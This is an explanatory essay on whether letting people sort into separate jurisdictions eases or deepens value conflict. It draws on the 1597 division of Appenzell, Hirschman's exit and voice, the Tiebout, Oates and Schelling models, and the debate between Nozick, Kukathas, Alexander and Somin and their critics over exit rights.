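# Does letting people sort into separate jurisdictions reduce value conflict or harden it?

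## What sorting, exit and value conflict mean

People who disagree about the rules they live under can argue, vote, or separate and live under different rules. Religious dissenters have founded colonies, regions have won self-rule inside larger states, and members of online forums have left to start their own. These are all cases of sorting, the process by which similar people come to share a jurisdiction, meaning any body that sets binding rules for its members. Scholars disagree about how sorting affects the original conflict. It may leave most people under rules they accept, with less reason to fight, but it may also reduce everyday contact between opponents, so that each side comes to think worse of the other.

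The Swiss land of Appenzell split in two in 1597. Its inner districts had stayed Catholic after the Reformation and its outer districts had turned Protestant, but together they still formed one member of the Swiss Confederation. In 1588 a group of Catholic cantons invited Appenzell to join a mercenary alliance with Habsburg Spain. According to Appenzell Innerrhoden's *Die Landteilung (1597)*, the Catholic half's own history of the split, the leaders of the inner districts wanted the money from soldiering abroad and hoped to strengthen their faith and perhaps restore religious unity across Appenzell. The outer districts refused. In 1596 the inner districts signed anyway, claiming the right to bind everyone, and mediation failed. In June 1597 each side held its own assembly and voted to divide, and six arbitrators from the Confederation settled the terms.

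TagesWoche's *Appenzell marks 500 years of Swissness* (2013) recounts that each parish chose its confession and parishioners who disagreed could move. The last article of the treaty dividing Appenzell left the halves free to reunite at any time, but they never have. After the division, they no longer had to agree on the Spanish alliance. For centuries they largely kept to themselves, with some friction. According to Appenzell Innerrhoden, people spread liquid manure during their neighbours' church holidays, and a traditional pilgrimage led to occasional scuffles. Whether the division calmed the conflict depends on what one counts as conflict and on how an undivided Appenzell would have fared, which can only be guessed.

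### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for such choices come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Exit means leaving a group, place or platform whose rules one rejects. Voice means staying and trying to change the rules by argument, protest or vote. Loyalty is the attachment that keeps some members from leaving when they could, so that they remain as possible reformers. Hirschman complained that economists neglected voice, and that political thinkers neglected exit or condemned it as desertion and treason.

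His best-known argument is that departures can harm the people left behind. Suppose a public school gets worse, and the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools. Those parents would have fought hardest to improve the public school. Falling enrolment may put some pressure on the school, but it has lost its most determined critics. Neighbourhoods can decline in the same way when the residents who most value safety and cleanliness leave first, because citizens' groups lose those members. The argument also applies to moral disagreement. If a strict town's reformers all move away, fewer people remain who can change its rules, and dissenters who stay because of a job, a sick parent or lack of money have fewer allies.

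The same book contains a less famous argument that points the other way. In *Exit Left*, the political theorist Robert Taylor presents both arguments, that easy exit can weaken voice and that a credible threat of exit makes voice more effective because the people in charge have something to lose by not listening. A husband who knows that his wife can afford to leave has reason to heed her complaints. Taylor concludes that as leaving gets easier, the weakest members are at first worse off, since only the better-off can go, but their position improves again once leaving is easy enough for everyone. He would therefore pay for the exit of those who can least afford it. His argument works best where the authorities want to keep the people who threaten to go. A majority that finds its dissenters a nuisance may be glad to see them leave, and then threatening to go gives them no influence.

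Having no way to leave can also be useful. If a government multiplies the price of water, residents can't stop drinking or buy it elsewhere, so joint protest is their only remedy. If leaving were easy, many of them would go, one household at a time, instead of protesting.

Adam Martin, in *Spillovers from Voice and Exit*, is more favourable to leaving. He argues that attention is scarce, so a speaker who gains influence in a debate takes it from somebody else. But a person who leaves can make it easier for others to leave, by helping to fill a community that like-minded people can join and by putting pressure on organizations that they all deal with. The argument is conceptual, with illustrations, and Martin says that a full evaluation would have to include other effects. One of them is Hirschman's drain, since a departure that helps the next person to leave can also hurt people who never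 leave.

In *Exit, Voice, and the State*, Hirschman (1978) extended his work on exit from firms and schools to governments, and found that exit both calms conflict and limits political development. He began with Jean-Jacques Rousseau's imaginary savage, who looks for food elsewhere after a scuffle over a meal, provided that nobody's pride is at stake. Leaving ends the dispute, but it also keeps groups small because they split whenever they quarrel. Hirschman compared this picture with reports on the Kayapó of central Brazil, among whom the losers of a formal duel must leave the village, out of shame, they say. Pride is plainly at stake there, and people fight before they part. He argued that the habit of leaving reinforces itself because people who can always walk away from a dispute have little occasion to build the political means of settling one.

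Exit and voice do not always trade off, however. In East Germany in 1989, large-scale flight to the West and growing street protests together brought down the communist government. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, contrasted this with the earlier pattern, in which the two had mostly been alternatives. In later reflections on *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, he recalled that he had first treated voice as a burden on whoever uses it, then was reminded by the American protests that followed the invasion of Cambodia and the Kent State shootings that it can also be a benefit. So people who find meaning in a struggle may keep it up even after sorting into a jurisdiction whose rules they like.

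### Five measures of conflict

"Value conflict" is a loose phrase. It covers at least five things, and a separation can push them in different directions.

Rule mismatch is the number of people living under rules they reject, including people who were never consulted. Both halves of Appenzell kept women out of cantonal votes until about 1990, and Innerrhoden admitted them only when a federal court forced it to, as TagesWoche reports. The division of Appenzell in 1597 did not help women who objected. They were an internal minority, a term for people inside a self-governing community who reject its rules or have no share in its power.

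Ideological polarization is the distance between people's positions on issues, and affective polarization is dislike and distrust of people on the other side. Either can exist without the other. Neighbours may disagree deeply about abortion and still lend each other tools, while supporters of rival parties with similar programmes may refuse to let their children marry each other.

Disputes between jurisdictions are those in which the parties are towns, states or forums, such as a lawsuit over a shared river or one state's refusal to recognize a marriage from another. Violence covers killing, injury and the use of force to drive people out. It is only loosely related to the other four, because fighting can stop when one side has won or fled, even if hatred is as strong as before.

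An invented example shows how the measures differ. Two neighbouring towns, Easton and Weston, have 1,000 residents each, and each decides by majority whether shops may open on Sunday. In Easton, 600 people want shops open and 400 want them closed; in Weston the numbers are reversed. Across the two towns, 800 people live under a rule they reject. If 300 dissenters from each town swap places, Easton has 900 supporters of open shops and 100 opponents, Weston has the reverse, and rule mismatch falls from 800 to 200.

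Nobody has changed an opinion, so ideological polarization among the 2,000 residents has not changed, even though the gap between the towns in support for open shops has grown from 20 percentage points to 80. A growing gap between places is therefore weak evidence that people's views have moved apart.

The numbers alone don't show whether the swap will make people dislike each other more or less. Before the swap, four in ten of an Easton majority member's fellow residents disagreed with the Sunday rule, and that person probably knew some of them as colleagues or as the parents of a child's friends. Afterwards, only one in ten disagree. If knowing people who opposed the rule had limited dislike, affective polarization will rise even as rule mismatch falls. If arguments over the rule had been causing the dislike, affective polarization will fall too.

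### Three channels

Sorting could change any of the five measures by altering who lives under which rules, who talks to whom, or what is left to fight over.

When people move to places whose rules suit them, or when a boundary gives a local majority its own rules, fewer people may face rules they reject. The economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, in which households choose among towns as shoppers choose among goods, rests on this effect. But sorting can also change the rules. A town with a large minority may settle on a compromise, such as letting shops open on Sundays only in the afternoon. Once most of that minority has left, the majority can drop the compromise, leaving the few remaining dissenters worse off than before.

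Sorting affects people's opinions and feelings by changing who they talk to. People who have sorted hear more from those who agree with them and less from opponents. Their views might grow more extreme, or they might come to see the other side as a caricature, though distance could also spare them the encounters that made them angry. Newcomers and local dissenters may also adopt the majority view, which reduces rule mismatch without anyone else moving but can widen the gap in views between places.

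The remaining channel is the agenda. Once Innerrhoden could make its own treaty with Spain, that treaty was no longer a decision for the whole of Appenzell. But separation removes a question from the shared agenda only if each side is content to let the other answer it differently, and two things can prevent that. One is spillover, an effect of one jurisdiction's rules on people outside it. Weston's residents, for example, may complain about Sunday traffic on its way to Easton's shops. The other is an external preference, a wish about the rules other people live under. Living in Weston can satisfy someone who finds Sunday trading merely unpleasant, but it does little for someone who thinks Sunday trading is a sin for anyone, anywhere.

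Withdrawing from a society can even provoke the people who remain. Hirschman saw leaving as part of an American tradition that ran from the Pilgrims to the hippies of his own day, a preference for "flight rather than fight". But in a passage of *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* reprinted in 1994, he suggested that the hippies drew hostility because their showy difference looked like an attempt to influence the society they had left.

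### Moving, devolving and forcing apart

Separation comes about in different ways, and evidence about one may not hold for another.

In a voluntary move, a person or household chooses to go somewhere with different rules. Even before they move, movers are often richer or younger than stayers, and they may care more about the issue. Hirschman stressed that people are unequally able to vote with their feet because of differences in income and wealth and, in the United States, racial discrimination. If movers are more contented than stayers, the difference could therefore reflect who moves rather than the effect of moving. Unequal ability to leave also matters for the philosophical argument that a right to leave is the safeguard that makes a community's self-rule acceptable.

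Devolution gives regions more power to make their own rules, without requiring anyone to move. For example, a national parliament may leave abortion law to its provinces, or a region may gain its own schools and police. Because people keep the same neighbours, any early effect must come almost entirely from changes in the rules and the political agenda, rather than in who talks to whom. Local minorities may find that the new rules suit them less. Even if devolution reduced conflict in a country, we could infer little from that about what happens when like-minded people cluster together.

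Forced separation includes expulsion, flight from violence, and borders imposed by armies or outside powers. It usually follows fighting, so its effects are hard to distinguish from the war's, and it creates new grievances over lost homes and the dead. A peaceful border after an expulsion is therefore poor evidence that voluntary sorting brings peace, and the bitterness of refugees does not show that people who move to a more congenial town will come to hate the one they left.

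Real cases mix these forms. In Appenzell, parishes received the power to choose their confession and most people stayed put, which was devolution. A Protestant in a Catholic parish could move, but his other options were to convert or to live under a rule he rejected, so such a move may not have been fully voluntary. People also had no right to settle on whichever side they liked, and for two and a half centuries this exclusion helped to keep the two populations apart. Protestants from the rest of Switzerland could settle in Innerrhoden only after the federal constitution of 1848, according to Swiss Spectator's *Das Dorf und der Kanton Appenzell Innerrhoden*, and around 1900 the half-canton had 373 of them.

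### What would count as an answer

The claim that sorting reduces conflict, and the claim that it hardens conflict, each need a separate test for each measure.

| Measure | Sorting reduces conflict if | Sorting hardens conflict if |
|---|---|---|
| Rule mismatch | fewer people live under rules they reject, counting those left behind | more people do, for instance because new majorities drop old compromises |
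| Ideological polarization | positions across the whole population move closer together | positions move further apart |
| Affective polarization | people dislike and distrust the other side less | people dislike and distrust the other side more |
| Disputes between jurisdictions | lawsuits, boycotts and border quarrels become rarer or milder | they become more frequent or more bitter |
| Violence | fewer people die, suffer injury or lose their homes to force | more people do, counting the separation itself |

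In every row, the right comparison is with what would have happened had people stayed together. A simple before-and-after count can mislead because regions often gain self-rule at the height of a crisis, when tension would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. They also gain it where hostility is already deep, which can make self-rule look like the cause of trouble it was meant to relieve. A short record can mislead too, because a split may bring relief within a year and estrangement only in the next generation, among children who have never met anyone from the other side.

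Sorting may well reduce value conflict on one measure and harden it on another. For example, a separation could spare thousands of people a law they hate but also make the two sides trust each other less. There is no common unit for adding these effects together. People could reasonably welcome such a separation if they care most about living by their own values, or reject it if they fear for the country's ability to act together.

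Even a clear fall in rule mismatch can have several explanations. Dissenters may have found a place that suits them, or they may have come to share the local view. They may also have stopped telling anyone what they think, and researchers who survey them in front of their neighbours will count that silence as agreement.

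## What formal models say sorting can and cannot settle

Economists who model sorting usually measure something close to rule mismatch, which is how far local rules and services fall short of what residents want. In the simplest models, those wants never change. These models can show how much mismatch people remove by moving, but not whether separation changes their opinions or makes them dislike each other, because the models exclude both effects by assumption. Later models let people vote, split their town or copy their neighbours, and in some of them more freedom to separate leaves people worse off on average.

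### Tiebout's model

Fischel (2006), in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, recounts that Charles Tiebout first proposed his idea in the early 1950s, as a graduate student in a seminar taught by the economist Richard Musgrave. The seminar was discussing public goods, such as police protection, which benefit everyone in a place whether or not they pay. If a government asks residents how much they would pay for more police, each has a reason to give a low figure and let others pay. Musgrave concluded that only politics could settle how much to provide.

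Tiebout (1956), in *A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures*, answered that people reveal what they want by choosing where to live. A family with children picks a town that spends heavily on schools, and a golfer picks one with a municipal course. Tiebout compared the choice to a shopping trip in which local taxes are the prices. His model has seven assumptions:

1. People move freely to the town that best fits their preferences, and those preferences are fixed.
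2. They know how towns differ in taxes and services, and they act on that knowledge.
3. There are many towns to choose from.
4. Jobs tie nobody to a place, as if everyone lived on dividends.
5. One town's services neither help nor harm people in other towns.
6. Each package of services has an ideal town size, at which it costs least per resident.
7. Towns below their ideal size try to attract people, towns above it try to shed them, and the rest try to stay as they are.

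Under these assumptions, people move until each lives in the available town that best fits their preferences, and every town's budget reflects what its residents want. Nobody has to argue or vote. The more towns there are and the more they differ, the closer the fit. With unlimited towns, each person could get exactly what he wants by becoming his own municipal government. Tiebout himself called this solution trite, and it would be even less useful to people who disagree about morals, since most moral rules concern how people treat each other.

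The same reasoning applies to Sunday closing or abortion as long as there is a town for every combination of rules. But ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible combinations of answers, so most people will have to accept some rules they dislike to get the ones they care about most.

### What fails when the assumptions fail

Tiebout himself considered the cost of moving. In his example, lifeguards across the country win higher wages, so taxes rise in every town with a beach. Residents who don't care about beaches must then decide whether the tax they would save is worth the cost of moving. Higher moving costs make the match between people and towns worse. Someone who rejects a town's moral rules faces the same decision, but leaving may also mean losing a job or daily contact with parents.

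Few people know much about the budgets of towns they might live in. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory*, an article based on a survey of more than 500 households, argues that the model can still work if a small group of movers is well informed, because towns compete for them and everyone else benefits from the competition. That may be true for the price of rubbish collection, which all residents want lowered. But residents want opposite things on a contested moral rule, so a town that changes its rule to please informed movers on one side makes life worse for people on the other.

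Limited land limits the supply of towns. Thomas Nechyba reviewed the long debate over this in a chapter of Ingram and Hong's *Land Policies and Their Outcomes* (2007). Wallace Oates found in 1969 that houses cost more where local services were better and taxes lower, which suggested that people do shop for towns. Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar replied in 1974 that the price difference also counted against Tiebout's model. If people will pay extra for a popular mix of services and taxes, new towns should copy it until the premium disappears. The premium persists because nobody can create enough new towns in the right places, so the best matches go to people who can afford the houses.

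Scarcity also forces people to accept some things they don't want in order to get others they do. Nechyba cites work by Patrick Bayer, Hanming Fang and Robert McMillan, who found that few mostly Black neighbourhoods in American cities had both good schools and safe streets. Black families who wanted those services usually had to live among mostly white neighbours, even if they preferred not to or faced discrimination there. The researchers attributed about half of the differences in the use of such amenities to racial sorting.

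Tiebout accepted that spillovers weaken his case. A town gains if its neighbour sprays its trees against Dutch elm disease and loses if its neighbour neglects law enforcement. He thought some services might have to pass to a larger authority where such effects are large. Nechyba adds that sorting by class and race could increase social tension, a cost that no town takes into account when it sets its policies. He also notes that evidence of measurable economic effects is sparse.

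### Oates on local rules and uniform ones

Unlike Tiebout's result, Oates's 1972 theory of federalism does not depend on people moving. His decentralization theorem compares local governments that each provide what their own residents want with a central government that provides the same level of a service everywhere. If the service costs the same either way and has no effects across borders, local provision is at least as good and usually better. *Optimal fiscal federalism* explains that when there are spillovers, the choice depends on weighing the inefficiency of central uniformity against that of local governments ignoring their neighbours.

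Easton and Weston, the invented towns that disagree about Sunday shopping, show how the two theories fit together. Any single rule for both towns would leave 1,000 of their 2,000 residents under a rule they reject. Letting each town follow its own majority cuts that number to 800 without anyone moving, which is Oates's effect. The swap of dissenters then cuts it to 200, which is Tiebout's effect. If opinion were split the same way in both towns, Oates's effect would be zero.

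The theorem assumes that a central government can't treat places differently. A national parliament that passed one Sunday law for Easton and another for Weston would do just as well as two town councils, so part of the advantage of local rule comes from this assumption.

People who can move may also undo some of the gains from local rule. *Inefficiencies from Metropolitan Political and Fiscal Decentralization* (Calabrese, Epple and Romano, 2011) extended the theorem to mobile households and fitted a model to realistic figures for a metropolitan area. With ideal flat taxes per household, dividing the area into several towns brought a gain worth 2.67% of average household income. With property taxes set by local vote, as is usual in the United States, the average household ended up slightly worse off than under a single government, mainly because poorer households bought small houses in rich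 suburbs, where they could use well-funded schools while paying little tax. Dividing the area into more towns, up to 100, did not fix this. The model concerns money and schools, but people can likewise move to a town for its jobs or schools while rejecting its moral rules.

### Schelling on mild preferences

In Tiebout's model people sort only as far as they want to, but Schelling (1971), in *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, showed that they can end up much more sorted than that. He placed members of two recognizable groups in a simulated neighbourhood and let anyone unhappy with the mix of neighbours move. According to Hayes (2013), families who would be happy with an even mix end up in enclaves where about 80 percent of their neighbours are of their own race.

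Each move changes the neighbourhood for other people. Suppose a woman has eight neighbours, four of them from her own group, and is content as long as she isn't outnumbered. One of the four leaves and nobody replaces him. Only three of her seven remaining neighbours are from her group, so she leaves too, which may leave somebody else outnumbered. Her arrival in a new street may also put a member of the other group there in a minority.

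A map of sharply separated groups is therefore weak evidence that people wanted to live apart. In *Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1969) examined how much one can infer about individual preferences from the pattern a whole population produces. If sorting by values works the same way, people could lose most of their everyday contact with opponents even though hardly any of them wanted to.

The model shows only that such a process is possible. The online notebook entry *The Schelling Model* (2012) calls it extremely beautiful but says it has nothing to do with how racial segregation arose in America, where laws, lenders and violence kept Black families out of white districts. Unlike race, opinions aren't always visible to neighbours, and a dissenter who feels outnumbered may change his mind or keep quiet instead of moving.

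### People who both vote and move

Tiebout's towns offer fixed packages, but real residents can vote to change theirs. Kollman, Miller and Page (1997), in *Political Institutions and Sorting in a Tiebout Model*, simulated citizens who vote for parties and move if another jurisdiction suits them better, while the parties adjust their programmes to win votes. Some political systems became unstable as citizens grew more diverse, and these did relatively badly with a single jurisdiction but relatively well with several. The explanation draws on simulated annealing, a search method that deliberately disturbs a passable solution to find a better one. Shifting policies prompt people to leave jurisdictions that suit them only moderately well, and they then sort themselves better. Seagren (2015) rebuilt the simulation in *A Replication and Analysis of Tiebout Competition Using an Agent-Based Computational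 Model*. Another version, the Computational Model Library's *Tiebout sorting*, reproduces the original outcomes fairly well.

Penn (2004), in *Institutions and Sorting in a Model of Metropolitan Fragmentation*, got a gloomier result from a simulation in which people can vote to break up their city. It starts with 100 people of different incomes in one city, on a ten-by-ten grid. The program draws a random line across the city, and the residents vote on whether to divide it there. If a majority agrees, the city splits, and then any two people in different cities may trade places if both would gain. This continues until no further split can win a majority and no swap would benefit both people.

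Over 5,400 runs of Penn's model with varying tax powers and voting rules, secession almost always lowered total welfare. Rich residents tended to gain and poor ones to lose, because the poor lost neighbours who had paid a large share of the taxes. Cities with more freedom to set their own tax rates split more often and did worse overall. When a breakaway area also needed 75% support among its own residents, there were fewer splits and total welfare was higher. Welfare fell partly because the model's voters are short-sighted and can approve a split without foreseeing the moves and further splits that follow. They also care only about taxes and services. People who separate over religion may not lose any tax money, although dissenters who stay behind do lose allies.

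*Dynamics of voting strategies and public good funding* (Engle and Morsky, 2026) models people who can change how they vote as well as where they live. Some always back one party, some join whichever side is winning, and some try to keep the vote evenly split. People copy more contented neighbours and tend to move where life is better. Newcomers drawn to a place with well-funded services may come to support the party that funds those services, but if enough of that party's opponents arrive at once, they can produce a deadlock and undermine the funding that attracted them. Spillovers also let some places rely on their neighbours' spending.

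Márton, Winkelmann and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Dynamics over Migration Networks*, removed deliberate sorting altogether. Their model has two communities and a yes-or-no question. Whenever two people who agree meet a third who doesn't, they may win him over, and people also move between the communities at random, regardless of their opinions. If *x* is the share of Yes in one community and *y* the share in the other, and the two are equal in size, then *x* changes at the rate

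γ*x*(1 − *x*)(*x* − ½) + μ(*y* − *x*),

where γ is the strength of local conformity and μ the rate of moving. The first term pushes each community towards its own majority view, and the second pulls the communities together. Opposite majorities can persist only if γ is more than eight times μ. (The equations imply that such a division survives small shifts of opinion common to both places only if γ is more than twelve times μ.) At a ratio of 50, the communities can settle at about 96% and 4% Yes. At ratios below eight, everyone ends up with the same opinion. So places can grow apart through conformity alone, and moving brings them closer if people move for reasons unrelated to their opinions. Chance matters too, especially in small communities. In two simulations from the same starting point, one pair of communities divided and the other reached agreement.

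### A worked example

None of these models includes a term for people's disapproval of rules in other jurisdictions. To see how much difference this disapproval can make, suppose that of 100 people, 60 want rule R and 40 want rule S. Each person loses 1 unit of welfare from living under a rule they reject and *e* units from knowing that others live under it. The numbers are illustrative.

If everyone lives in one jurisdiction under R, the 60 supporters of R lose nothing. Each of the 40 supporters of S loses 1 for living under R and *e* for knowing that others do, so the total loss is 40 + 40*e*. If the two groups live in separate towns, each under the rule it supports, all 100 people still know that others live under a rule they object to, so the total loss is 100*e*. Sorting reduces the total loss only if *e* is below 2/3.

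| Arrangement | Total cost | If *e* = 0.5 | If *e* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jurisdiction under R | 40 + 40*e* | 60 | 72 |
| Two fully sorted towns | 100*e* | 50 | 80 |
| Two towns, with 10 supporters of S unable to leave R | 10 + 100*e* | 60 | 90 |

Now suppose that separation itself raises *e* from 0.5 to 0.8, because people no longer meet anyone from the other side. Sorting starts out better than staying together, at 50 against 60, but ends up worse, at 80 against 60, since *e* would have stayed at 0.5 if people had stayed together. Any rise beyond 0.6 would reverse the result. But if distance lets tempers cool and *e* falls to 0.3, the figure for sorting drops to 30. Whether *e* rises is an empirical question. In some experiments, talk among like-minded people made their views more extreme, which is one reason to fear that *e* might rise.

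Sorting is less attractive when some people can't move. If ten supporters of S have to stay in the R town, they still suffer the full harm of living under a rule they reject, and *e* must be below 1/2 for sorting to be the better option. Suppose the R town also drops an old compromise after most of its dissenters leave, so that the rule harms those ten people by 2 each instead of 1. Then *e* must be below 1/3.

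The result is even more sensitive to what people object to. In the example, *e* is the same whether one person or sixty live under the rejected rule, which fits someone who objects to the rule existing anywhere. Others may care how many people live under it. If each person's loss is proportional to the share of the population living under the rule they reject, and reaches *e* only when everyone does, the losses in two sorted towns total 48*e*. Sorting is then better whenever *e* is below 5.

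### Sen's paradox and other people's rules

Sorting would win by 0 to 40 if *e* were left out on the ground that how other towns live is none of one's business. But the economist Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that this kind of respect for other people's choices can conflict with another principle that seems just as hard to reject: if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should rank the preferred outcome higher.

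Sen's example has two men, a prude and a man Sen called lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would most like the prude to read it, would next like to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it. If each man decides whether he himself reads it, the prude will not and the lewd man will. Yet both men would prefer that the prude read it. Whichever outcome society chooses, it either overrides one man's decision about his own reading or rejects something that both men prefer.

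Two self-governing towns with only one Sunday market licence between them could have the same problem. They might make a deal, just as the prude might agree to read the book if the lewd man gives it up. But each man would then be tempted to cheat in private, so somebody would have to check what he was reading.

Another way to avoid the problem is to count only people's preferences about their own lives. Tiebout noted in a footnote that this doesn't fit every public decision. He wrote that someone who wants strong national defence thinks a less worried neighbour ought to want it too, and is not content to let that neighbour pay less for it. Many moral convictions are also about what other people should want or do. An American in a free state who opposed slavery objected to what people did in other states, and counting only her preferences about her own life would have left out that objection.

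## The philosophical case for living apart, and its critics

Anyone who proposes that people with incompatible values should live apart must accept either that slavery in one state was no business of its opponents in other states, or that no community may allow slavery. Banning slavery everywhere requires an authority strong enough to enforce the ban, and defenders of living apart disagree most about how strong that authority should be.

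Robert Nozick, a philosopher, Chandran Kukathas, a political theorist, Scott Alexander, a blogger, and Ilya Somin, a legal scholar, have each defended some version of the idea. None of them puts it in exactly this form, but the argument has five premises:

1. People's values differ so much that no single set of rules suits everyone.
2. It is wrong to force rules on people who would rather go their own way in peace.
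3. A community may therefore have strict rules, even illiberal ones, if its members are free to leave.
4. People in one community have no claim over how willing members of another live.
5. An authority above the communities can keep the peace and protect the right to leave without imposing values of its own.

### Different values, different rules

Nozick (1974), in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, asked readers to picture Moses, Picasso, Gandhi, Elizabeth Taylor and dozens of others living in one ideal society. He could not believe that one society would be best for all of them. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people found communities, try them out and leave the ones they dislike. Even if one best society existed, he argued, nobody could design it in advance, so people would do better to try many kinds and abandon the failures.

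A believer in one true way of life can reply that corrupt people choose badly and that someone must first make them good. Nozick answered that the reformers are fallible too, so few people would trust them with the power to silence everyone else.

*The Liberal Archipelago* (Kukathas, 2003) pictures a free society as a set of competing and overlapping jurisdictions instead of a hierarchy. Kukathas's main concern is conscience. According to *Living According to Conscience* (Baccarini and Perhat, 2021), he holds that nobody should have to live in a way they cannot in good conscience accept, and that a liberal state violates this principle when it imposes equality on groups that reject it. Baccarini and Perhat object that his remedy protects the conscience of whoever runs the group, while dissenters have to live by their leaders' beliefs. Kukathas would let dissenters and leaders separate, so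 his defence of illiberal groups depends on dissenters being able to leave.

In *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014), an essay on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander started from a problem with the rule that people may do as they like unless they harm others. He pointed out that tobacco advertising, or media that demean women, may do real but indirect harm. If the law ignores such harm, people suffer it, but if the law counts it, every group can call whatever it dislikes a harm, and the argument never ends. He imagined a newly discovered archipelago where people who want protection from some influence could found a community without it.

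Somin (2014), in *Foot Voting, Federalism, and Political Freedom*, compared moving with voting. An American has about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding a presidential election, and nobody would say that a person had religious freedom if he had those odds of choosing his own religion. Someone who moves to another state usually gets what she chose, so she has more reason than a voter to learn the facts. The comparison slightly favors moving, though, because she can only choose among existing sets of rules, while a voter has some influence, however tiny, on the rules themselves.

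### Is a right to leave enough?

Most liberals think people must be free to form associations and to leave them. Kukathas is unusual in thinking that these freedoms are also sufficient, as Norton (2021) observes in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*.

Nozick explored the power of exit with a thought experiment. Suppose you could create any world you liked, with any inhabitants, but each of them could leave for a world of their own imagining, whose inhabitants would have the same right. You couldn't rule as an exploiting king, because your subjects would all move to a copy of your world without you in it. Only worlds that nobody wanted to leave would last. But Nozick had to rule out designing people to want above all to live in the world you made, since they could then be abject slaves and still never leave. A real community comes close to this excluded case when it raises children who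 never hear of any other life.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin made a related objection in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). She argued that a right to leave must be realistic, and that in many traditional groups girls have the least chance of using it, though they may have the most reason to, because they get less schooling, marry young and learn early to defer to others.

Baccarini and Perhat report that Kukathas replies with the case of Fatima, a villager whose role is to be a wife and mother. She has never rejected this life and nobody forbids her to leave, so he considers her free even if she doesn't know she could leave. Baccarini and Perhat answer with the case of Meliha, who lives under similar rules and finds them outrageous, but believes that women live this way everywhere. Nobody coerces Meliha either, but even if she learned of a better place, she might not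 survive the journey, and her upbringing has given her no skills for living there.

Kukathas can say that every choice means giving something up, and that an employer who raises wages gives workers more to lose by quitting without wronging anyone. Baccarini and Perhat respond that Meliha's prospects outside her community are miserable because of what the community deliberately did. Fatima and Meliha look the same to an outsider, since both stay. So the fact that few people leave a community is weak evidence that its members accept its rules.

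Poverty and ordinary attachments also keep people from moving. Alexander himself doubted that many would go. Americans can move freely among fifty states with different laws on taxes, guns and schools, yet he saw little political migration between them. Somin is more hopeful, citing a 2008 survey in which 45 percent of Americans had moved between states at least once, and census data showing that households with incomes below $5,000 a year were twice as likely to do so as the general population. But these figures count moves of every kind, including moves for a job or cheaper rent.

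Private groups can also make life unbearable without using force. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes a white association that shuns a family and ostracizes any white person who won't join in. Each member is only exercising his freedom to choose his company, but together they create something like apartheid, and their victims may have nowhere to go. Nozick held that a person with only bad options still chooses voluntarily if everyone who narrowed those options acted within their rights. This keeps his theory consistent, but only by denying that the family's predicament makes its choices any less free. A contributor to a Liberty Fund discussion (2016) agreed that force is in a moral category of its own, but thought it naive to ignore the other ways groups can damage their members' lives.

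Intervening on women's behalf has risks too. Parekh, in *Varied Moral World*, a reply to Okin, describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who wore headscarves partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. Many French feminists saw the headscarves only as a sign of subordination. He thinks that requiring minorities to reform before they receive group rights would be impractical and would backfire. Zucker (2022), in *Between Intra-Group Vulnerability and Inter-Group Vulnerability*, rejects the choice between exit rights and state intervention. She argues that scholars have overlooked how the state itself helps make women in minority groups vulnerable, and that taking this into account reveals other remedies.

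### What people who live apart owe each other

Even if everybody could leave, some people would still object to what goes on elsewhere. Nozick answered that knowing others live in ways you find offensive may make you very unhappy, but it doesn't harm you or violate your rights. (He allowed small communities more latitude, since neighbours there can't avoid seeing what offends them.) In the worked example with rules R and S, this amounts to setting *e*, the loss from disapproving of other people's rules, at zero. That settles which losses the law should count, but people will still feel the losses it ignores, and may go on boycotting or hating their neighbours because of them. It also doesn't answer the opponent of slavery, who was objecting on behalf of people who had never consented.

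Living apart may also end a useful kind of argument. When people share a government, those who want a rule have some reason to justify it to the people who must obey it. *Rights of Exit* (2009) notes that members who complain about a group's internal restrictions may instead be told "love it or leave it".

King (2004), in *Democratic Hopes in the Polycentric City*, makes a similar complaint about cities divided into many self-governing jurisdictions. He imagines a woman born into a poor, violent neighbourhood. She has the same legal liberties as anyone else, and the city's boundaries may even be efficient, but her liberties are worth less to her because of where she was born and the rules that keep neighbourhoods unequal. Following the philosopher John Rawls, King argues that her fellow citizens owe her arrangements she could reasonably accept. If a rich suburb is a separate jurisdiction,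 its residents can more easily tell her that their schools and taxes are their own affair. King would accept such boundaries only if they give people a fair chance both to move and to stay loyal to a place, and leave room for public challenge.

Alexander's case suggests the reply that Catholics and Protestants can live in peace without settling which religion is true. He considers it a great merit of religious freedom that they don't have to argue about it. This reply works for rules that affect only the people who accept them, but it doesn't help King's citizen, because the suburb's boundary affects her even though she lives outside it.

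Leaving can also weaken voice, as Hirschman warned. Taylor reports Richard Dagger's objection that high mobility turns residents into "citizen-consumers" who shop for cities as they shop for clothes and lose the habit of governing themselves. Somin replies that most voters also know little about national politics, even though leaving a country is very hard, so easy exit can't be the main cause of their ignorance. That is a fair point about knowledge, but Dagger also worries about people's attachment to the places where they live.

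### How much must the communities still agree on?

However far apart people live, somebody has to stop one community from invading another and help members who want to leave. The four writers differ greatly on how much this shared authority should do.

| Writer | What the common layer does | What communities decide |
|---|---|---|
| Kukathas | Communities tolerate each other and may not hold members by force; no single authority stands over them all | Almost everything, including how to raise children |
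| Nozick | A minimal state prevents invasions, settles disputes and enforces the right to leave | Property, permitted books, sexual conduct and much else |
| Somin | A federal government keeps some powers, probably including limits on what regions can do to land and other property that owners can't take with them | More than most regions and towns decide now |
| Alexander | A united government polices war, pollution, unwanted media, exit and child-rearing, and taxes some people who move | Their form of government, economy and moral code |

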